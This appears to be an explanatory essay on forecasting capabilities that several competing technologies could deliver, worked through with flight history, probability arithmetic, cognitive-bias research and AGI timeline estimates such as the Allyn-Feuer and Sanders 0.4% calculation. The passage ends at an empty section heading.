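# Forecasting a capability that several competing technologies could reach

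## What changes when several technologies could deliver the same capability

By the 1890s engineers had a strong argument that nobody would fly by flapping a pair of wings. Muscle power grows more slowly than weight, so a bird eight times as heavy as another of the same build has only about four times the power. This is why the largest birds need a run or a perch to get airborne, and a person wearing artificial wings is worse off than any of them. More than two centuries of trials had produced short glides, broken bones and at least two deaths. The argument held for practical purposes, but it applied only to muscle-driven wings, and there were other ways to get a person into the air. Balloons had carried passengers since 1783, and in December 1903 the Wright brothers flew with fixed wings, propellers and a petrol engine.

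A capability is something people can do, whatever the method, and a route is one technological approach that could deliver the capability by itself. Human flight is a capability, and muscle-driven wings, balloons and powered aeroplanes are routes to it. A capability fails to arrive only if every route to it fails, so forecasting the capability differs from forecasting any one technology.

Forecasters call a model conjunctive if every step in a series must succeed. To put a satellite into orbit on a given rocket, for example, the engines must light, the stages must separate and the guidance must work. In a disjunctive model, the capability arrives if at least one route succeeds. Real cases usually contain both, since each route is itself a chain of steps. An aeroplane needed enough lift, a light enough engine and some means of keeping its balance, all in the same machine. A machine that lacked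 one of them was useless, but its failure did not affect the balloon, which was a separate route to flight.

### The arithmetic of two routes

Suppose two technologies, A and B, could each deliver a capability. A forecaster gives A a 10% chance of success by 2035 and a 30% chance by 2040, and gives B 15% and 20% for the same dates. Each probability covers success at any time up to its date, so it can rise but not fall as the date moves later. The dates matter because B is more likely than A to succeed by 2035 but less likely to succeed by 2040.

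The chance that the capability arrives by 2040 is one minus the chance that both routes fail. We assume for now that the routes are independent, meaning that learning how one fares does not change the probability of the other. A fails with probability 70% and B with probability 80%, so both fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the capability arrives with probability 44%. The same calculation for 2035 gives 23.5%. If A and B were both necessary steps in one plan, the chance by 2040 would be 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%.

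Adding 30% and 20% to get 50% double-counts the 6% of cases in which both routes succeed. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that probabilities can be added only when the events exclude each other.

Independence is often a poor assumption. To relax it, a forecaster needs conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. Suppose A and B both need a cheap, light battery that does not yet exist. B's success would be evidence that the battery exists, so A's chance given that success might be 60% instead of 30%. This is positive dependence. Dependence is negative when one technology's success makes the other's less likely, for instance because investors abandon the other route. The table sorts 100 imagined futures by which technologies have succeeded by 2040, under three assumptions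 about dependence. In every row, A succeeds in 30 futures and B in 20.

| Relation between the routes | Both succeed | Only A | Only B | Neither | Capability arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive dependence: A has a 60% chance if B succeeds | 12 | 18 | 8 | 62 | 38% |
| Independence | 6 | 24 | 14 | 56 | 44% |
| Extreme negative dependence: A never succeeds if B does | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 50% |

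We can use these numbers to work out how much a proof that A cannot work should lower the forecast. If the two routes are independent, the chance of the capability falls from 44% to 20%, which is B's own chance. Under the positive dependence in the first row, it falls to about 11%, because B succeeds in only 8 of the 70 futures in which A fails. The reason A fails therefore matters. If flapping wings fail because human muscles are weak, that tells us little about a machine with an engine, but if they fail because no known material is light and strong enough, the aeroplane may have the same problem.

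### When it arrives and which route delivers it

A forecaster needs to predict both the arrival time, which is the date any route first achieves the capability, and the winning route, which is the one that achieves it first. In the independent case, the capability arrives by 2040 in 44 of the 100 futures. Only A succeeds in 24 of them, only B in 14, and both in the other six, where the earlier one wins. A is therefore the favourite, winning in between 24 and 30 futures. But a forecaster who considers only A will put the chance of arrival at 30%, because they miss the 14 futures in which only B succeeds.

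A forecaster can be right about when a capability will arrive but wrong about which technology will deliver it, or the reverse. Suppose one forecaster expects the capability by 2040 through technology A, and another expects it through technology B, but not before 2060. If B succeeds in 2038, the first is right only about the date and the second only about the technology. Scoring just one of the two questions would overstate how well one of them did.

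In a 2014 article for The Conversation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated when human-level machine intelligence would arrive and which method would produce it as separate questions. He cited a survey of leading AI researchers that put a 50% probability on machines being able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person by 2050. He thought the figure was not unreasonable but wanted wide uncertainty in both directions. He committed to much less on method, writing that more than one path should eventually succeed but that "we don't know which of them will get there first."

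Experts can differ on the second question. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Katja Grace, 2014), a set of notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could pick more than one. The groups surveyed gave similar answers except on whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in great detail and running a model of it on a computer. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose it, compared with 46% of those attending conferences on artificial general intelligence. A forecast that gave only a date for human-level machine intelligence would not show this disagreement.

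Which technology succeeds first can also matter, apart from when it succeeds. Bostrom preferred a mathematical approach to one that relies on brute computing power, because he thought developers would have to understand what they were building for the first to work, but could succeed with the second without much understanding. To know what to prepare for, people need some idea of which technology will produce the capability, as well as when it will arrive.

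### The case for expecting a way through

In *Technology Forecasting*, the independent researcher Gwern (2014) uses this logic to criticize pessimists in general for assuming that a technology must work in one particular way. In Gwern's schematic example, D depends on C, C on B and B on A. The critic finds that A probably will not work and concludes that D will not happen. This may be a sound criticism of that design, but it is a weak forecast of D over ten years, because engineers can replace A, do without it, or reach D by a system that shares none of those parts. Leaving out these options can only lower the estimated probability of D, so a forecaster who finds that one design fails has to keep looking for others that could work.

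*Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?*, a nineteenth-century Scientific American article, drew a conclusion about human flight in general from premises about a machine driven by its passenger's muscles. It proposed using the legs as well to make up for weak chest muscles, and it identified the missing ingredient as a material as strong, rigid, elastic and light as a goose quill. Nobody knew of one, and the article concluded that "until such materials are discovered man will not fly."

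Gwern accepts that some obstacles have no way round them, either because a law of physics rules out the result itself or because every version of a technology has to pass through the same hard step. Gwern's example of a shared hard step comes from iterated embryo selection, a proposal to select for chosen traits over many "generations" of human cells in the laboratory. It requires turning stem cells into eggs or sperm and back again, and Gwern thought there was probably only one effective procedure for that. The rival proposal was to synthesise a whole human genome from scratch, and chemists have many methods of joining the units of DNA together. Although embryo selection had a considerable head start, Gwern bet that synthesis would arrive first, because researchers could switch methods whenever one stalled. The number of ways round each obstacle therefore affects which technology arrives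 first as well as when the capability arrives.

The argument's logic is hard to fault, but the evidence for it is weaker. Gwern's historical cases (the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, Edison's light bulb, and the replacement of vacuum tubes by transistors) are successes picked with hindsight, so we cannot use them to estimate how often the pessimists were right.

Bostrom made a similar claim about superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. As Grace summarised it, having several possible paths makes it more likely that people will get there somehow. A commenter on *SRG 4*, the reading group's next set of notes, objected that there were not really many paths and that they were not independent. The commenter thought that organisations, enhanced humans and brain-computer interfaces all had limits, which left only AI programs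 and brain emulations with a realistic chance, and even that was doubtful.

Both parts of the objection are relevant. A route that cannot reach the capability adds nothing to the total chance of arrival, however plausible it looks. A route that succeeds mostly when another does adds little. In the table, B raises the chance of arrival by 14 points if the routes are independent and by 8 if they share the battery. A modest version of Bostrom's claim still holds. Another route with some chance of working cannot make the capability less likely if it takes nothing from the others. How much more likely it makes the capability depends on its own chance of success and its ties to the other routes, neither of which can be determined from the number of routes.

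### Leaving routes out, and piling them up

Forecasters can go wrong in two opposite directions. They can ignore the alternatives, or they can heap up weak alternatives until success looks certain.

People seem inclined to the first mistake even when nothing is hidden from them. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel with three bets:

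- drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, a 50% chance;
- drawing red seven times running from a bag that is 90% red, with the marble put back each time, a 48% chance;
- drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, a 52% chance.

Most subjects preferred a bet on seven successful draws in a row, each with a 90% chance, to the even bet. They also preferred the even bet to a bet on at least one success in seven draws, each with a 10% chance, so they chose the worse odds both times. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the chance of a single draw and do not adjust far enough. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who gives the best-known route a 10% chance will probably stay too close to 10% for the capability. The same bias leads people to overestimate the chance that a long chain of steps will succeed, as in the development of a new product,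 and each route is such a chain. A forecaster could therefore be too optimistic about every route and still too pessimistic about the capability, and the net effect is not obvious in advance.

A long list of steps can also make an event look nearly impossible. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 named six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver allowed at most 50% for each and arrived at about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 75%. One problem was that the probability of a late stage has to be conditional on success in the earlier ones, and a candidate who has already won four rounds is stronger than the one Silver had pictured in August. Another was that the sixth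 stage, a convention fight, turned out to be optional, because Trump collected enough delegates in the fifth to avoid it. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* acknowledges that one surprising result does not prove that 2% was a bad estimate at the time. Multiplying the stages gives the right answer when each figure is conditional on the stages before it and every stage is necessary, so Eliezer Yudkowsky's advice, quoted on the same page, to avoid this style of reasoning altogether goes too far.

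Forecasters can just as easily make the opposite mistake and overestimate the chance that at least one route succeeds. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates add up when a forecaster combines many alternatives. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. Raising each estimate to 5% increases the total to about 40%. The post adds that people seldom write out these calculations. They just say that the case for something "is disjunctive", so nobody can see which estimates are too high.

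In *Fault Trees*, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1978) ran an experiment with diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. People were quite insensitive to what a diagram left out, and they judged a branch more important when the diagram split it in two. A list of routes to a capability has the same form, with ways to succeed in place of ways to fail. If the finding carries over, forecasters will hardly notice when their list omits a route, and they will give too much weight to a route they have split in two.

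A forecaster therefore starts by defining the capability without naming a method, then lists the possible routes and reserves some probability for routes nobody has thought of. The forecaster next makes an estimate for each route, combines the estimates, and corrects for dependence between them. Finally, the forecaster compares the result with the capability's own trend and with past cases.

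## Defining the capability and listing the routes

"Human flight" could mean several different capabilities. It could mean lifting a person off the ground and bringing them down alive, which balloons achieved in 1783. It could also mean taking a person to a chosen place, even against the wind, which a balloon cannot do because it drifts. A forecaster who wants the harder capability might write "flight in a machine heavier than air". That excludes the balloon, but it also excludes the airship, which floats on gas but has an engine and could get the passenger there just as well. It is better to exclude the balloon by requiring that the aircraft can reach a chosen place, even against the wind.

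A usable definition has five parts, shown here for flight:

- **Result:** what people can do once the capability exists. A person travels through the air to a place chosen before departure.
- **Standard:** how well and how reliably. The trip covers at least 50 kilometres in winds of up to 20 kilometres an hour, and nine attempts in ten succeed.
- **Cost:** the most that one use may cost. A trip costs no more than ten times the rail fare.
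- **Date:** the deadline, and the event that fixes the arrival time. The capability arrives on the day of the trip that completes the required record, whenever the newspapers hear of it.
- **Judge:** who decides, and on what evidence. A named committee watches the trips and checks the accounts.

To check that the definition doesn't specify a method, we can ask whether the committee could decide without looking inside the machine. People may have good reasons to care about the method, but those belong in the forecast of which route will win. The right threshold depends on what the forecast is for. The Wright brothers' longest flight in December 1903 covered about 260 metres, so under this definition the capability arrived years later than the textbook date.

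### What a loose definition costs

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked in two ways when machines would outperform people at everything. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers." "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. For both questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work, such as jury service, where being human is itself an advantage.

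Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (1,714 respondents) and in 2116 for full automation of labor (774 respondents). The second date is 69 years later, but it should be no later than the first if occupations are made up of tasks, because machines that can do every task could then do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports an earlier round with 352 respondents, in which the 50% point for full automation was 122 years away. The gap between the two dates exceeded sixty years in all three rounds of the survey, so it is unlikely to be due to one unusual sample.

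Grace and colleagues do not know why people gave later dates for occupations than for tasks, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People answering about occupations had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

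That last misreading is easy to make. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which is the reading the question was meant to rule out.

The survey's definitions require machines to do the work better and more cheaply, but they are difficult to apply. For its narrower milestones, the survey counted a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done, so two honest judges might disagree for years about whether a task had become feasible.

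How a forecaster asks about the date also affects the answer. Grace and colleagues gave half their respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, and gave the other half fixed probabilities and asked for years. For high-level machine intelligence, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 in the second. They could not tell which format was more accurate, so they weighted both equally. A forecaster working alone can answer the question both ways and use the difference to judge how firm the estimate is.

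When a forecast covers several routes, specialists may answer different questions without noticing. If one estimates when route A will be feasible and another estimates when people will have adopted route B, the combined figure does not describe any event. A good definition prevents this, but it will not make everyone agree. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when advanced AI will arrive, even when they share a definition.

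### Which entries count as separate routes

After defining the capability, the forecaster lists the ways to achieve it. Two entries are separate routes only if one could fail for a technical reason that would not also stop the other. Two workshops using the same design are therefore one route, even if one goes bankrupt and the other continues. The forecaster accounts for the additional attempt when estimating that route's chance of success.

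It helps to apply the test in both directions, as the table does for some candidates from the history of flight.

| Entries | What could stop only the first | What could stop only the second | How to list them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle-driven wings; aeroplane with an engine | Human muscles are too weak | No engine is light enough | Two routes |
| Aeroplane; airship | The pilot cannot keep it balanced | The gas leaks | Two routes that share a component, the engine |
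| Aeroplane; the same aeroplane with a heated cabin | Nothing | The heater is too heavy | One route |
| One design in two workshops | Nothing in the technology | Nothing in the technology | One route with two attempts |

The heated cabin shows why a forecaster should check whether each route could work if the other failed. An aeroplane with a heated cabin can fail where a plain one works, but it can't succeed unless the plain one could too. Listing the heated version as a separate route therefore doesn't raise the chance that the capability arrives, and a forecaster who gives it its own probability counts the aeroplane twice.

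Nearly every route could be split into narrower ones that still pass the test. A biplane's struts might break where a monoplane has none, for example, but a forecaster need not list the two separately. Suppose a route has a 20% chance of success. If the forecaster splits it in two, gives each half 15% and treats the halves as independent, the total rises to about 28% without any new evidence. A split is worth making when the evidence about the two halves differs, or when it matters which one succeeds first. A route can also be too broad. With a single entry for "powered flight", a forecaster could end up lowering the estimate for airships because of bad news about wings, which airships do not need.

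Routes that share a component are listed separately as long as each can also fail on its own. The forecaster notes the shared component beside each route that needs it, for use when combining the estimates. If every route needs the same component, it is simpler to estimate that component once and then judge each route assuming the component exists.

A hybrid of two technologies should have its own entry if it can succeed with parts that would not be enough separately. A balloon cannot steer, and an engine may be too heavy for any wing to lift, but the two together may make a useful airship. A hybrid that works only if each parent technology works alone doesn't need an entry, because either parent would already have delivered the capability. The forecaster should also decide in advance which entry to count as correct if a hybrid reaches the capability first. Otherwise supporters of both parent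 technologies can claim to have predicted it.

### How the list affects the estimates

A list also changes the judgments of the people who use it. In the *Fault Trees* experiments, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein used a diagram of the reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches that included a weak battery, a faulty ignition system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Other mechanics saw a version with three branches missing. They should have put all the cases from those branches under "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. People who were not mechanics overlooked even more.

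Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained results like this in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)),

where s, the support, measures the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind. Naming the parts of H tends to increase its support, either by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten or by making familiar ones more vivid. Suppose "some other technology will do it" has a support of 2 and its alternative a support of 8. The judged probability is 20%. If naming three such technologies raises the support to 4, the judged probability becomes 4/12, or 33%, although the event is the same. Spelling out the alternative has the opposite effect.

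Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on doctors. They gave 59 hospital physicians at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The others saw a list that also named appendicitis and two more diagnoses. They gave those three diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%, and gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

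In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a man with a heart attack. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. These add up to 164%, though exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen. When there were only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the estimates of 149 medical students added up to 99%. People therefore seem to neglect alternatives that nobody has named, rather than simply exaggerating the probability of whatever they are asked about.

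These results don't establish that a longer list always gives a better answer. In the car experiment, the two groups' answers were inconsistent, but we can't tell which group was closer to the real causes of breakdowns. The heart attack estimates could be compared with frequencies in the medical literature, and all four averages were higher than those frequencies.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies political forecasting, found a similar problem when he asked experts to imagine in detail the possible break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy (Econlib, 2006). Before the exercises, the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had raised their probabilities for things that did not happen, so their accuracy fell. The effect was strongest among open-minded experts judging their own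 specialty, the people a forecaster would most want to consult about possible routes.

In Maya Bar-Hillel's marble bets, from *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people underrated the chance of at least one success, which seems to point the other way. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (1989), found that people very often made a more blatant error, judging "A or B" to be less likely than one of the two alone, as though they were averaging. Someone who thinks this way may become less confident that a capability will be reached after hearing of an additional, unlikely route to it.

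These findings are consistent because they concern different steps. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the chance of each draw and only had to combine them, while Tetlock's experts had to estimate the chances of the parts and overestimated them. A forecaster can make both errors. If six independent routes each have a true chance of 5%, the chance of at least one success is 26%. After studying the routes closely, a forecaster might give each one 10%. Combining those estimates by feel might produce an answer not far above 10%, which is too low. Combining them correctly gives 47%, which is too high because the estimate for each route is still too high.

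Checking that the numbers add up to 100% would have caught the problem in Tetlock's exercises, but that check works only when no two outcomes can both happen. Several routes may succeed, so their chances of success can total more than 100%. The forecaster should therefore also write down each route's chance of coming first by the deadline, add the chance that nothing arrives by then, and see whether the total is 100%. It also helps to estimate how many of 100 imagined futures have each route coming first. Tversky and Koehler found that the parts exceeded the whole by less when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities.

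### The share for unlisted routes

The list also needs an "other" entry for routes the forecaster has not thought of. The car experiment suggests that the first estimate for this entry will be too low. To test this, the forecaster can repeat the experiment on colleagues, giving one group the full list and another a list with some well-known routes removed. The forecaster can then check whether the second group's estimate for "other" is larger by as much as the first group gave the removed routes.

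Redelmeier and colleagues advise breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail. A forecaster could split "something else" into an old idea that nobody currently funds, a method borrowed from another field, and an invention that does not yet exist. Naming these may inflate the total, so the forecaster should estimate it with and without the split and keep both figures as a range.

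Past cases provide a check that depends less on imagination. Suppose a forecaster finds ten capabilities for which someone had published a list of routes as far ahead as the current forecast, and in two of them the winner was not on the list. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, estimates the chance of another surprise by adding one to the number of surprises and two to the number of cases, which gives 3/12, or 25%. With no surprises in ten cases it would still give 1/12, about 8%, so even then the forecaster should keep an entry for unlisted routes. The estimate depends on which cases the forecaster chooses, and famous surprises are the easiest to remember, which can make it too high.

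This 25% is a share of arrivals. To forecast arrival, we need q, the chance that some unlisted route succeeds by the deadline. In the earlier example with independent routes A and B, at least one succeeded by 2040 in 44% of futures. If the unlisted routes are independent of both, the capability arrives by 2040 with probability 0.44 + 0.56q. An unlisted route comes first whenever it succeeds and both A and B fail, which has probability 0.56q. If we assume it also comes first in half of the futures where a listed route succeeds too, that adds 0.22q. Setting the total, 0.78q, equal to a quarter of the arrival probability gives q of about 17%, which raises the chance that the capability arrives by 2040 from 44% to about 54%.

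The figure should be smaller for 2035, because someone still has to think of the approach, fund it and make it work. It should also be smaller if the listed routes look likely to fail because the problem itself is hard, since an unknown route would probably face the same difficulty.

A sceptic may object that a forecaster could adjust this entry to reach any answer they liked. The best defence is to publish the past cases behind the entry, say in advance what would count as an unlisted winner, and show how much the forecast changes with the entry. In the example, halving q lowers the chance of arrival to 49%, and doubling it raises it to 63%. If a decision would change within that range, it depends more on the guess about unknown routes than on anything the forecaster has learned about A or B.

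## Estimating the chance of a single route

In the running example, technology A has a 30% chance of delivering the capability by 2040. To estimate this, a forecaster can list what A's developers still have to achieve. Suppose they need a battery half as heavy as today's, a control system that works reliably, and a way to manufacture the product within the cost limit. Battery weight has been falling by 5% a year, which would halve it in about thirteen and a half years. That is close to the deadline, so the forecaster gives the battery a 50% chance of being ready in time. If it is, the forecaster gives the control system a 75% chance. If both are ready, manufacturing within the cost limit has an 80% chance. All three are necessary, so A's chance is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.8, or 30%.

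Effort and past performance both affect these figures. Five teams trying different battery chemistries are more likely to succeed than one, but five teams using the same chemistry may all get stuck at the same point. If A's developers have been promising the battery within five years for the past fifteen years, the weight trend is a better guide than their latest promise.

The forecaster can then set the steps aside and ask how often similar projects have succeeded. Imagine 20 earlier technologies that had got about as far as A, with about as much time left. Five succeeded in time, nine failed for technical reasons, and investors dropped the other six because a rival had already won. Nobody knows how those six would have turned out. The success rate is 25% if all of them would have failed and 55% if all would have succeeded. Leaving them out gives 5/14, or 36%. That is reasonable if they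 were as promising as the rest when work stopped, but a technology that has just lost to a rival may have been doing worse than average.

### What each estimate is conditional on

The forecaster should estimate A's chance assuming that its developers keep working until 2040 or until they succeed, whatever happens to B. Lowering A's chance because B might succeed first is a mistake, since B's success would also deliver the capability. In the independent case, both technologies succeed in 6 of 100 futures. If B comes first in half of those and A's investors then give up, A will succeed in 27 futures instead of 30. Using 27% for A would lower the forecast for the capability from 44% to about 42%, although the capability arrives in the same futures as before. The error is larger when the rivals are more likely to succeed.

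A route can also lose funding before any route has succeeded, in which case the capability may not arrive at all. If route A has a 30% chance of success with steady funding and no chance without it, and the chance of steady funding is 80%, then A's overall chance is 24%. The forecaster can use either figure but has to apply the same conditions to every route. When several routes depend on the same funders, it is easier to assume steady funding in each estimate and account for its possible loss when combining them.

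### Whom to ask

The people building a technology usually know its obstacles best, but they also have reasons to favour it. They chose to work on it, and their jobs or investments may depend on other people's confidence in it. In 2016 several large carmakers said that cars able to drive themselves without human help, at least under some conditions, would be on or near the market by 2021, but they were not. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, 2023) lists forecasts like this from carmakers and company founders, as well as dates missed by the leaders of OpenWorm, a project to simulate a nematode worm on a computer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose these cases to illustrate over-optimism, so the list can't be used to estimate how common it is.

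Outsiders can be too optimistic as well. In 2017, an AI researcher who later criticised Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that people would be able to hail a self-driving taxi in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023. The actual number was zero or one. Specialists are sometimes too pessimistic. In 2023, AI researchers predicted that AI would not write simple Python programs until 2025, though it probably already could.

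A company's forecast for its own technology can be hard to judge even when it is specific. In March 2025 the AI developer Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* restated the prediction in more measurable terms and gave reasons to doubt it. Anthropic could see results from its own models that outsiders could not, but it also had a stronger motive to believe in those models. The predicted period has not yet ended.

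It helps to ask specialists about each step separately, and to ask people working on a rival technology the same questions. If A's developers give each of its three steps an 80% chance, their estimates imply a 51% chance for A. B's developers might give the battery 25%, the control system 75% and manufacture 80%, which implies 15% for A. Averaging the two totals would hide that their disagreement is almost entirely about the battery. The forecaster can investigate that disagreement, starting with the weight trend and the accuracy of each group's earlier battery forecasts.

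### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied this kind of reasoning to transformative AGI, which they defined as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with $25 an hour as the limit. They estimated the chance of ten events by 2043, each conditional on the ones before it. The last column gives the running product of these estimates.

| Event | Chance, given the events above | Product so far |
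|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| Engineers invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Industry greatly expands the production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
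| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities will almost always give a small number, which would be misleading if they had ignored alternatives or used unconditional estimates. They denied doing either. They argued that their steps were generic and did not depend on any particular algorithm or design. Their main technical commitment was that the AI would run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories. They also said they had adjusted their estimates for the earlier steps. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would be building chip factories and power plants much faster than ours, and would face a higher risk of war. The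 same method gave 41% by 2100, so most of their doubt was about the deadline. Sanders worked at OpenAI, so not every insider gives a high estimate.

An estimate built from generic steps covers other routes if every route has to pass through all of those steps. Commenters disputed that every route does. One thought that neither faster-than-human learning nor a great expansion of chip production was necessary. Removing those two steps raises the product to about 2.2%. The same commenter pointed out that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could already write text for far less than $25 an hour. This did not show that AI could do nearly all work that cheaply, but it suggested that 16% was too low for the cost step. Raising that step to 80% as well would bring the product to about 11%.

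Another commenter objected that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms, for example, need fewer chips. The commenter compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each quantity to be above its own average, which gives 1 in 32 when the right answer is one half. Sanders replied that the estimates were conditional, but this does not solve the problem. In the example, one half is the correct conditional probability at each step, and 1 in 32 is the correct chance that all five quantities are above average, but the question was about their sum. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did allow for some substitution by averaging over a wide range of computing needs to get the 16%.

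Some commenters doubted that the conditional estimates fully assumed the success of earlier steps. The risk of war derailing progress came largely from a possible invasion of Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. But if industry had already expanded production enormously, as an earlier step requires, Taiwan would probably matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have been too influenced by where factories were at the time.

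The list was also one-sided. Five of the ten steps cover events that could derail progress, and none cover events that could speed it up. A commenter suggested adding an international race, scientific breakthroughs made by an AI too expensive for ordinary work, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of enabling a world to meet a deadline it would otherwise miss, the estimated total probability rises above 14%. At 1% each, it is about 3%, or eight times the original figure. Even 1% may be too high, because these events are unlikely to make enough difference in worlds that would otherwise miss the deadline by decades. Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

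### The multiple-stage fallacy and the replies to it

Several commenters said that the 2043 estimate committed the multiple-stage fallacy, as Nate Silver's 2% forecast for Donald Trump had. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, gave three reasons why multiplying the chances of many stages tends to produce too low an answer:

- People do not condition strongly enough. Even those who know that each probability should assume success so far find it hard to imagine how much that success would change their minds.
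- They overlook alternatives, so some of the stages they list are not really necessary.
- They prefer middling probabilities and are reluctant to write 98% or 99%, so adding stages lowers the answer whatever the truth is. A sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to add more.

Forecasters can easily underestimate how much a series of middling probabilities lowers the final estimate. If an event has a true probability of 90% and a forecaster divides it into 24 necessary stages, the conditional probabilities have to average about 99.6%. A forecaster who gives each stage a cautious-sounding 95% gets 29% for the event. In the Trump case, the prediction markets' 75% after four stages implied something like 80% and 90% for the last two. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* notes that those figures might have sounded overconfident without a market to support them.

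Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied in a post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, that his probabilities were conditional and that he had considered the main alternative to scanning the brain and running it on a computer, which was to revive the frozen body itself. He gave that alternative less than 0.1%. He said he had not been looking for a low answer, since he had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up. He admitted that his first version had put too much weight on "other" causes of failure, which he had since corrected. He also agreed that nobody can fully imagine having watched a series of unlikely things happen, and he thought this was a reason to trust such estimates less.

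Kaufman still thought the method was useful because it makes people consider obstacles they would otherwise overlook in planning. He pointed out that businesses successfully estimate how many potential customers will get through each stage of a purchase, and that Yudkowsky had given only two examples of the method failing. A participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its best forecasters used the method all the time, according to a comment on Yudkowsky's post that quoted a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page. This is only modest support. A business can measure each stage using thousands of customers, but someone forecasting a new technology may have no data for the later steps.

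*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024) reports an experiment in which people forecast an adversary's actions both directly and through component judgments that the researchers then combined. Combining the components seemed to help the weaker forecasters and make the best ones less accurate, and it worked better on difficult questions. The components were not a chain of engineering steps, so the finding may not apply to technology forecasts. If it does, a forecaster who already judges a technology well has less to gain from dividing it into steps.

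The product rule itself is not in doubt. For four events,

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C).

Multiplying probabilities works whether or not the events are independent, provided each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. If a jar holds sweets that are all the same colour, equally likely to be red, green or blue, the chance of drawing a hundred blue sweets in a row is one third, because after the first blue one every later draw is certain to be blue. Using one third for every draw would give a far smaller number, but the mistake would be in the probabilities, not in multiplying them.

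### Small overestimates across many routes

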